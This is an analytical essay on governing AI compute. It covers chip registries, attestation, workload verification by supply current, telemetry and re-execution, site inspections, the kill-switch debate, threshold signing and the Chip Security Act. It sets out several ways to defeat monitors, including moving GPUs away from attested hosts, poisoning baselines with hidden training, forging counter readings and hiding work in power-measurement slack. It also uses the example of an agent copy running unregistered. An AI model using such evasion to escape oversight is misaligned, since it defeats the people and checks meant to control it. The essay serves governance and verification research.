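A register of chips doesn't show what a chip is doing. The entry for the contractor's rented H100 could list the correct owner, site and serial number while the chip ran the forgotten copy. The entry would name the cloud provider, which might not know what its customer had started. To find the copy, the freight company would need the provider's rental records and a way to tell from outside what the machine was running.

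The register also needs a cutoff. Covering only data-centre accelerators would miss the contractor's gaming card, but covering every card that can hold an 8-billion-parameter model would include a huge number of home computers, whose owners would have to report each sale to a neighbour. A threshold based on the total capacity under one owner seems more practical. It would catch the 10,000 missing accelerators but miss a few small agents on small machines.

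## Checking workloads on machines that cannot attest

An A100 doesn't support attestation, but the server that hosts it may. If the server has a security chip, a registry can check which operating system and GPU driver the server started with. The approved software can include a program that looks up each job in the registry and passes only registered jobs to the GPU. Because the GPU runs only what its host sends it, an unregistered job doesn't start while the approved software is running.

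This makes host attestation the only substitute discussed here that prevents unregistered work; the others detect it, some within seconds and some weeks later. It would suit a cloud provider whose customers have no physical access, or a company that wants to stop its own staff from running workloads it doesn't know about. Like the gates in a cluster, it is weaker against the owner, who can start the server with different software and keep using the GPU.

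The owner can also leave the server's software unchanged and move the GPU to another machine. An A100 doesn't need authorization from its original host, so it will run jobs in any compatible server with a working driver. The original server still passes attestation because its software hasn't changed.

The gate could count the GPUs attached to it so that the registry could detect a missing one. But an A100 can't sign its serial number, so a counterfeit device could report the same number. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that would make such a substitution harder. A protected program on the host's CPU sends the A100 a random challenge, and the A100 uses it to compute a checksum over the code it is running. That code is as fast as the researchers could make it and occupies the whole GPU. If someone has altered it, the checksum should be wrong or late.

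SAGE needs no security hardware in the GPU, but it assumes that the checking program and the GPU are in the same machine, where a message between them takes about 500 nanoseconds. If the owner moves the GPU, nobody has to run the test on the new server. Repeating the test on the old server would show that the GPU was gone, but not where it went. Host attestation therefore needs other evidence that the GPU has not been moved, or a way to check the GPU's work that doesn't depend on the host.

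### Checking declared work from the supply current

A GPU's electricity use changes with its work, and a sensor on the supply cable can record these changes without relying on the operator's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether such a sensor could be used to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared.

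Kimpson clamped a current probe around the auxiliary supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The H200 can attest, but the test didn't use that feature, so the method might also work on an A100, which cannot attest. Training counted as prohibited work, while idling, reading prompts and generating text with a small language model of 168 million parameters were permitted.

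The analysis divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, such as how the signal's strength was spread over different frequencies. Kimpson trained a model only on windows of permitted work, so it never saw an example of a training workload. The model scores each new window by how much it differs from the permitted work. The threshold is the score that 95% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work stayed below. In continuous monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

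The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had deliberately disguised. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is less reassuring than it looks because the GPU was idle for all but about 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but a test that short is statistically compatible with as many as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 110 an hour across 1,000 GPUs. A registry could connect the monitor to a power switch to stop undeclared work within seconds, but at that rate it would also keep interrupting legitimate work.

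An alarm means the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may or may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared scientific-style calculations. Such alarms would be a nuisance to an inspector looking only for training, but they are close to what an inspector enforcing a registry needs.

However, the monitor doesn't identify which model is running. Kimpson didn't test whether it could detect one language model answering requests in place of another. Two models of the same size and design do nearly the same arithmetic, so their currents may be hard to tell apart. The experiment gives little reason to expect an alarm if the contractor's forgotten copy of the freight agent's model were on a GPU declared for a similar translation model.

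### Why the baseline has to be honest and complete

The monitor compares current work with baseline recordings of permitted work. These recordings must be made on the operator's own GPU, where the operator controls the software.

If the baseline leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor may treat it as prohibited. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. The monitor is useless in that state, but inspectors can at least see that something is wrong.

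Other mistakes produce no warning. In another test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to train the model but kept it in those used to set the threshold, a mistake an honest inspector could also make. Idling was so unlike the data the model had been trained on that the threshold rose high enough to let training workloads through. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

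A dishonest operator could cause a similar failure by training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings made the monitor miss one of the disguised runs completely. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and confirm that the GPU is doing only what the operator says. They should also test the finished monitor with known prohibited work. Ordinary training isn't a sufficient test, because the monitor still detected it even when the added 90 seconds made it miss the disguised run.

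A single visit isn't enough to record a reliable baseline either. Baselines that Kimpson took from single recordings flagged 29% of the same permitted text generation when it ran on other days. Each new kind of workload in a registry might therefore need several witnessed recordings before it could run without setting off false alarms. This would be manageable for a site that runs three models all year, but probably not for a cloud provider whose customers change models every hour.

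### Classifying workloads from usage data

Workload classification means identifying the general type of work a GPU is doing, such as training a model, running one or something unrelated to AI. It doesn't need a baseline for every permitted job, because the classifier learns from labelled examples collected elsewhere.

The easiest data to collect comes from counters already in the GPU, which measure things like power draw, temperature and memory use. NVIDIA GPUs have had them since the Pascal generation, which is older than the A100. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second on nine GPU models, including two versions of the A100. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, of kinds not in the classifier's training data, accuracy was between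 43% and 87%.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows without training. In a data centre with 1,000 GPUs running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 30 at any moment. The counter readings also reach the classifier through software that the owner controls, so an owner could report invented readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs a protected path from the counters to the verifier, a kind of hardware feature that old GPUs lack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives an earlier accuracy figure of 95% for cloud providers' usage data, but only for customers who aren't trying to mislead the provider.

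An external probe avoids forged readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier hadn't seen. They tested one H200. To use the method, a regulator would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Their two published classifiers also did poorly on Kimpson's recordings. One labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the disguised training runs entirely.

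A single power meter for a whole site would be much easier to install. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large run. All the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

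All these classifiers can detect training on a machine registered for inference, but they can't tell whether the freight agent's model is registered, because it does inference either way. Rahman and Tajdari mention a more detailed profiler that can tell families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy, but it adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, which makes it too slow to run continuously.

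### Re-running a sample of declared work

A verifier can check which model produced an answer by running the declared model on the same input and comparing the results. The operator keeps a log of inputs, outputs and settings, and the verifier picks entries at random to repeat on trusted hardware. If 1% of the log is false and every false entry fails the comparison, checking 300 entries gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

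Rounding in computer arithmetic complicates the comparison. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. Changing the order can slightly change the rounded result, which occasionally changes the next word a language model generates.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for small differences between the operator's results and the verifier's. A language model assigns a score to each possible next token, and the software uses random numbers to choose among them. If the operator and the verifier start from the same random seed, they choose the same token more than 98% of the time. The verifier measures how far the remaining choices are from its own. With 300 tokens of output, this measurement almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter.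 Small changes were harder to detect when the verifier had to accept results from both A100s and H200s, because results from honest operators then varied more.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that much of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results if the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together) were the same. The batch size changes as the server runs, so the operator has to log it each time the model runs. The operator would also have to avoid a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

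Cankaya also reproduced the outputs of A100, L40 and H100 GPUs exactly on an ordinary CPU. A registry could use this method to check an A100's work years later without keeping A100s of its own. Emulation is presumably slow, but the registry would need it only for a small sample of the work.

Re-running the logged work identifies the model, which the current probe and the classifiers can't do, but it can't find work that the operator left out of the log. For example, the operator could accurately record every translation and also run the freight agent's model on the same GPU without logging it. To rule this out, the verifier would have to show that the logged work accounts for everything the GPU did.

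A power meter is of limited help in checking workloads on machines that cannot attest, because the energy used by each operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per 16-bit operation on an A100. If an operator declares 10¹⁸ operations, those operations alone could use anything from 1.10 to 2.19 megajoules, excluding overhead. A reading of 2.19 megajoules could therefore mean that the declared work used the maximum energy per operation, or that it used less and the GPU also ran undeclared work.

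In the worst case, their method couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the A100's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in 16-bit operations, and the A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work, and the operator accepted several other restrictions, the maximum hidden work fell to 5.9%. Across 1,000 A100s, that equals the computing power of 59, enough to run dozens of copies of a small agent's model.

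Where to do the re-running is also a problem, because the verifier needs the operator's model and some of its customers' requests, both of which may be confidential. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a data centre that all the parties trust to keep the work secret, and call this "a tall order". Agreeing on such a data centre would probably be easier for a national regulator and the companies it checks than for two rival governments.

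### Inspecting the site

Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These measures could begin immediately and would deal with the main weakness of host attestation, since an A100 in a sealed server under a camera is hard to move unnoticed.

Inspectors can easily count the A100s in a rack, but they can't see what the chips are running. They learn more if they also attach current probes, witness baseline recordings or collect logs for re-running workloads. They can interview staff too, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the value of interviews depends on how well any accomplices can lie.

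There seem to be no published trials of how often inspectors would find an unregistered workload in a data centre. Inspectors would also need to know which sites to visit, because they could check every declared site perfectly and still miss a workload running at an undeclared one, such as a contractor's office.

### Four policies for old hardware

A government that wanted a registry would have to choose which of these checks to require for which machines. It could isolate old accelerators at guarded sites, limit their network connections, exempt small numbers of them, or retire them.

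| Policy | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate them in guarded sites, where every job enters through an attested server | Moving the hardware, guards, cameras and inspections | An owner who gets around the guards, or a registered job that conceals another |
| Limit their network connections | Old chips can't join large training runs, and new models load slowly | Any model that fits within one group of chips |
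| Exempt owners with only a few | Almost nothing | Every small agent on an exempt machine, and owners who pool their chips |
| Retire them | Replacement hardware, and probably compensation | Chips that owners don't hand in |

Isolation is the only one of the four that blocks unregistered jobs while letting old chips keep working. It makes most sense for large clusters, where one set of guards and cameras can cover thousands of GPUs. A university could hardly justify the same guards and cameras for 16 A100s.

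Network limits work well against large training runs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. If the outside connection carried 1 megabyte a second, it could handle the text from all 128 chips generating 1,000 tokens a second each, which is about half a megabyte a second at 4 bytes a token. But two groups jointly training a model with 8 billion parameters would normally exchange about 16 gigabytes of updates at every step, which would take nearly four and a half hours. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit.

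The limit hardly affects a small agent. Someone could load an 8-gigabyte model over the same connection in a little over two hours, or bring it in on a drive. After that, the agent would need to exchange only text and could run at full speed.

Exempting small numbers of chips would leave universities and small companies alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about exemptions, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. An exemption would also make a registry of every running AI system incomplete. If each owner could keep 100 unregistered A100s, one owner could legally run at least 100 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model without anyone else knowing.

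Retiring chips that cannot attest removes the problem for every chip that owners surrender. The roughly one million A100s sold since 2022 have about the computing power of 300,000 H100s. Replacing them with that many H100s, at an assumed $25,000 each, would cost $7.5 billion, excluding servers. The owners most willing to trade in their chips would probably be those who would have registered their workloads anyway.

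A sensible policy would probably isolate the large clusters, exempt the smallest owners and offer to buy hardware from the owners in between. Network limits would be worth adding if the government was also worried about large training runs. These measures would not detect the contractor's copy on a single old GPU in an office, so the freight company would still need to be able to cut off that copy's access to the payment account.

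## Who would hold the power to refuse

A government could isolate or retire old accelerators without help from the companies that made them. To use attestation, it would depend on keys and lists that manufacturers control. A system in which accelerators refused unregistered work would involve four powers, and a different party could hold each one:

| Power | What a holder could do by misusing it | Who holds it today |
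|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | Pass off a fake chip as genuine, or revoke a real one | NVIDIA for its GPUs, Intel and AMD for their processors |
| Publishing reference values | Approve flawed firmware, or make every machine with a certain version fail | The same manufacturers for firmware, and whoever builds the boot image for the rest |
| Admitting workloads to the registry | Exclude a competitor's or a critic's model | Nobody, except companies within their own systems |
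| Signing or withholding permission | Stop an honest operator, or let a dishonest one continue | Key brokers for particular models, but nobody for the whole chip |

Manufacturers also sign their chips' firmware, which could undermine any division of the other powers. If the law let only a public agency issue licences and the GPU's firmware checked them, NVIDIA could still release an update that skipped the check or accepted a second key. To prevent this, the chip would have to require the agency's signature on updates as well as NVIDIA's. Petrie's off-switch design avoids the problem by building the agency's public key into the circuits, where no update can change it. But then nobody can replace that key if someone steals the matching private key.

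### NVIDIA's leverage over its customers

NVIDIA says it can't switch off a GPU it has sold, but it does decide who gets the next ones. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks the identity and location of their GPUs to help catch smuggling.

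According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates location from server data and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites the research centre CSET, which puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, usually enough to tell Malaysia from China. Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025.

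A neocloud that wants GPUs reportedly also has to tell NVIDIA who its customers are and how much computing each of them needs. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the original report, which appeared in The Information. NVIDIA declined to comment.

A manufacturer could support a registry by supplying only cloud providers that refused unregistered workloads. This might be quicker than legislation, since a provider that depends on the next shipment of chips has a strong reason to comply. But a company would then decide which AI systems could run, and NVIDIA publishes AI models that compete with some of its customers' models.

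### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA has argued strongly against giving anyone control over chips after their sale. Its 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, responds to proposals for hardware that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent.

NVIDIA argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It says good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't bring down a system, whereas a built-in switch gives attackers the same target on every chip. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its GPUs.

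NVIDIA bases its historical argument on the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to obtain the keys. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

The commercial argument against a kill switch is that it could reduce trust in American technology. NVIDIA compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. A foreign hospital or bank might avoid such a chip even if nobody ever used the switch.

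The single-point argument also applies to compute licences, although they fail differently from a remote "off" command. Someone who stole the authoriser's signing key could issue licences to anyone but couldn't use the key to stop a chip. If the key were destroyed, however, every chip would stop once its licence expired, because nobody could renew it. If the matching public key were built into the circuits, the chips would never work again, which would fit NVIDIA's description of "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

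Its list of machines at risk is less convincing. A rule could cover only data-centre accelerators and leave out the GPUs in scanners and cars. But some hospitals rely on AI that runs in data centres, so some risk would remain.

The Clipper chip is a useful precedent, partly because its best-known flaw helped users evade the government. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data the government needed to find a user's key. About one random forgery in 65,536 would pass, so a user could keep trying until one did and then encrypt messages the government couldn't read. A registry's designers would have to worry about owners who exploit such flaws, as well as intruders.

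### Owner control, open designs and limited purposes

Supporters of location checks reply that a security mechanism doesn't have to be secret or able to stop anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The checks it describes time a signal to a chip to estimate its position within about 50 miles. The chip's owner would control the software, which would be transparent and unable to read the chip's work or slow it down. The Action Fund points out that NVIDIA itself distinguishes user-controlled software from a hardware backdoor.

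That answer is good for location checks, but not for a rule that chips refuse unregistered work, because such a rule has to hold even when the owner wants to break it. If the freight company's contractor controlled the mechanism, he could turn it off. Even for location checks, owner control looks rather limited under NVIDIA's new requirement, because a neocloud that refuses the software risks its supply of GPUs.

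The design could be public and still allow refusal. Outsiders could inspect the circuits and code that check licences, as Petrie and Aarne propose for their guarantee processor, and look for hidden commands. They would also need to take apart some finished chips, because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

It is harder to limit what a registry can be used for than what a location check can be used for. Software that only estimates a chip's position can't be used to ban a model without a further update. A licence check could serve almost any purpose, because it works the same way whether the registry refuses a stolen model, a foreign competitor's model or one that helps journalists search leaked documents. The limits would therefore have to be in the registry's rules for admitting models.

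The law could require a registry to accept every complete application unless the workload matched a short list of prohibited cases. Applicants could appeal refusals to a court, and their existing licences could continue until the court decided. The registry could publish each refusal and its reason in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. These rules would protect honest operators, but an operator with a dangerous model could use an appeal to keep it running. The registry would therefore need a separate emergency procedure.

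### Requiring several signatures

The most direct reply to the single-point argument is to require approval from several parties. In a threshold signature scheme, each party holds a share of a signing key, and at least a fixed number of them must take part to produce a valid signature. The chip checks the result like an ordinary signature.

Suppose five bodies hold shares and any three can sign. If each body had a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of a thief getting at least three would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single signer. But the thefts might not be independent, because if all five bodies used the same software, one flaw could expose all their shares.

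The arrangement also has to protect operators from a wrongful shutdown. Licences expire, so the signers can stop a chip just by not signing. If there are *n* signers and a licence needs *k* of them, *k* signers can permit a workload and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With five signers, the choices include:

| Signatures needed | Signers who could wrongly permit a workload | Signers who could wrongly stop one |
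|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any 1 | All 5 |
| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 5 | All 5 | Any 1 |

With *n* signers, the number needed to approve a workload and the number needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1, so making wrongful permission harder makes wrongful shutdown easier. Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise if both mistakes are about equally bad. If the registry mainly feared a catastrophic model, it might require all five signatures and accept that one stubborn or bankrupt signer could stop everyone.

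The choice of signers also matters. The American government split each Clipper key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department, but this didn't reassure critics, because both agencies answered to the same president. A better group for a national registry might include a regulator, a court-appointed body, a manufacturer and representatives of operators and the public, though no such arrangement for AI chips is close to use.

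### What a registry would reveal

Privacy is also in dispute. Attestation can prove that a machine is running a registered workload without revealing the weights, prompts or customers' data. A registry of all workloads would still be sensitive, because it would show who runs which model and where.

A registry that lists workloads by hash can still reveal what they are. Anyone can download an open-weight model, calculate its hash and search the registry for it. If a clinic had registered a model for detecting a particular disease, a reader could learn what the clinic was doing. Changes in the registry would also be revealing. A company that increased its registration from 1,000 servers to 8,000 in a week would probably be about to launch a product. If the registry stored the attestation results, anyone who stole them could find out which machines had outdated firmware.

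A registry could hide which model an entry refers to by adding a secret random number *s*, which the operator shares only with the verifier. The entry would contain H(*s* ‖ *W*) rather than *W*, the plain hash of the weights, so an outsider who knew *W* couldn't find the entry without *s*. But two companies running the same model would then have different entries, so if the model proved dangerous, searching the registry for one string wouldn't find all its users.

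The registry could also let machines prove that they have a valid entry without revealing which one. The security chip's specifications have long included a related technique, direct anonymous attestation, which proves that a chip is genuine without identifying it. With a similar method for workloads, the freight company could revoke its agent's entry, and the contractor's copy would fail at its next renewal. This would stop the payments without telling the company where the copy had been or who had started it. Since a workload can be stopped without being located, a government that only needs to stop workloads should probably not collect their locations.

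A similar argument is already under way about location data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would hold the data and report only credible evidence of smuggling or tampering to the authorities. It adds that operators already monitor each GPU's power use, which can reveal training schedules. The comparison is fair but limited, because operators who collect data on their own machines aren't giving it to a government.

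The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the mechanism could endanger the United States itself, because American and allied buyers would get the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw might learn the location of chips in sensitive military or government systems.

### The Chip Security Act

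No American law makes accelerators run only registered workloads, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't either. It is meant to detect whether exported chips have reached countries that aren't allowed to have them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips within a year. The mechanism could be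 a location check by signal timing, an on-site inventory, or a trusted company's confirmation that it still controls the chips. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States.

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill allows kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it explicitly forbids them. The wording in Huizenga's amendment is weaker and would not prohibit them. Nothing in the amendment "may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

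The difference could matter later, because the Secretary would also have to study improved mechanisms and could then require them on exported chips. A court might decide that the clause rules out kill switches then too, but a clear prohibition would settle the question.

The Senate's version worried opponents more. It included a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes this as a kill switch in effect, which is an overstatement because a feasibility study doesn't put anything into a chip. Huizenga's June text omits that study but includes one on preventing unauthorised use, which could examine similar methods.

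The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This seems to conflict with the Action Fund's assurance that the data would stay with companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the March version for leaving the record optional, because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman, who notes that she has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections, which would give a cheat time to move the chips, instead of random ones.

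The bill has become less demanding over time. Rehman points out that the original deadline for basic mechanisms was 180 days, half the current deadline. The March version required companies to report chips that failed a check, while under the June text the final rule "may include" such a requirement. The June text would also let the Secretary waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

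The industry's main public objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put that view in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

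Foster's account is the only evidence of those discussions, but it is plausible. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that location checks in software were "technically feasible to develop", and NVIDIA has since told its overseas customers to install such software. The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because none of this shows that the checks would work reliably on millions of chips.

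By early December the bill was close to passing as part of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his approval was the last one the negotiators needed. As of 4 December they hadn't released the combined text, so the clause on kill switches could still change.

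Another measure, a Commerce Department rule, comes closer to controlling use. Faisal reports that since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points American export rules normally use, the limit is about 750 H100s. The licence depends on who the customer is, and the customer can then run any model.

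Foster plans to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The licence would cover the chip, and nothing in the published account suggests that it would name workloads. But the bill would put the power to withhold permission into American law, and if it covered exported chips, foreign owners would need that permission too.

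### Registries inside companies, countries and treaties

A company's internal registry raises few of these problems. The freight company already has authority over its servers and staff, so it can decide which agents to admit and sign the list itself. An employee who disagrees can complain to a manager. But the registry would miss the contractor's copy on a rented machine unless the contract with the contractor or the cloud provider covered it.

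A national registry could reach that copy, because a government can order every cloud provider in the country to refuse unregistered work. But the registry would also hold competitors' secrets, and the government could use it to shut down a company it disliked. It would therefore need appeals, published refusals and independent signers, which an internal registry can do without.

Neither would help if the contractor had rented a server abroad. An international registry could help, but its members would have to agree on who admits workloads and who signs. They would probably exclude military systems, and each would then have to trust the others not to hide civilian work on those systems. Governments could start smaller, with each country running its own registry and answering requests from the others about particular hashes.

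China's public objections show how difficult a shared system would be. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The agency referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and no public evidence shows that they do.

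A year later China's embassy in Washington objected to the three chip bills on broader grounds. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, accused the United States of politicising and weaponising trade and technology, and warned against "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A permission system would give any importing country a stronger reason to object. Suppose a country bought 100,000 accelerators that needed a new American licence every week. If the two governments had a trade dispute, Washington could shut down all of the accelerators within a week by refusing to sign new licences. A promise never to do so would offer little protection in a serious conflict. The importing country might also worry that licence applications would reveal what its companies and ministries were running.

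Such a country would have good reason to buy chips without the lock, even if they were slower. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that broad export bans push other countries towards Chinese technology, and that location checks would let the United States sell to them safely. Licences could undo that advantage, because a chip with a location check keeps working during a dispute, while a chip with an expired licence stops.

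Requiring several signatures doesn't solve the problem for two rivals. If either government's signature is enough, each can approve its own workloads and neither can restrain the other. If both signatures are necessary, each can shut down the other's accelerators. Adding a third signer and requiring any two signatures would remove both vetoes, but the third signer would decide every dispute, and the rivals would have to agree on one they both trusted. Longer licences would reduce the threat of a shutdown, since a country with a year-long licence would have a year to find other chips. They would also make revocation slower.
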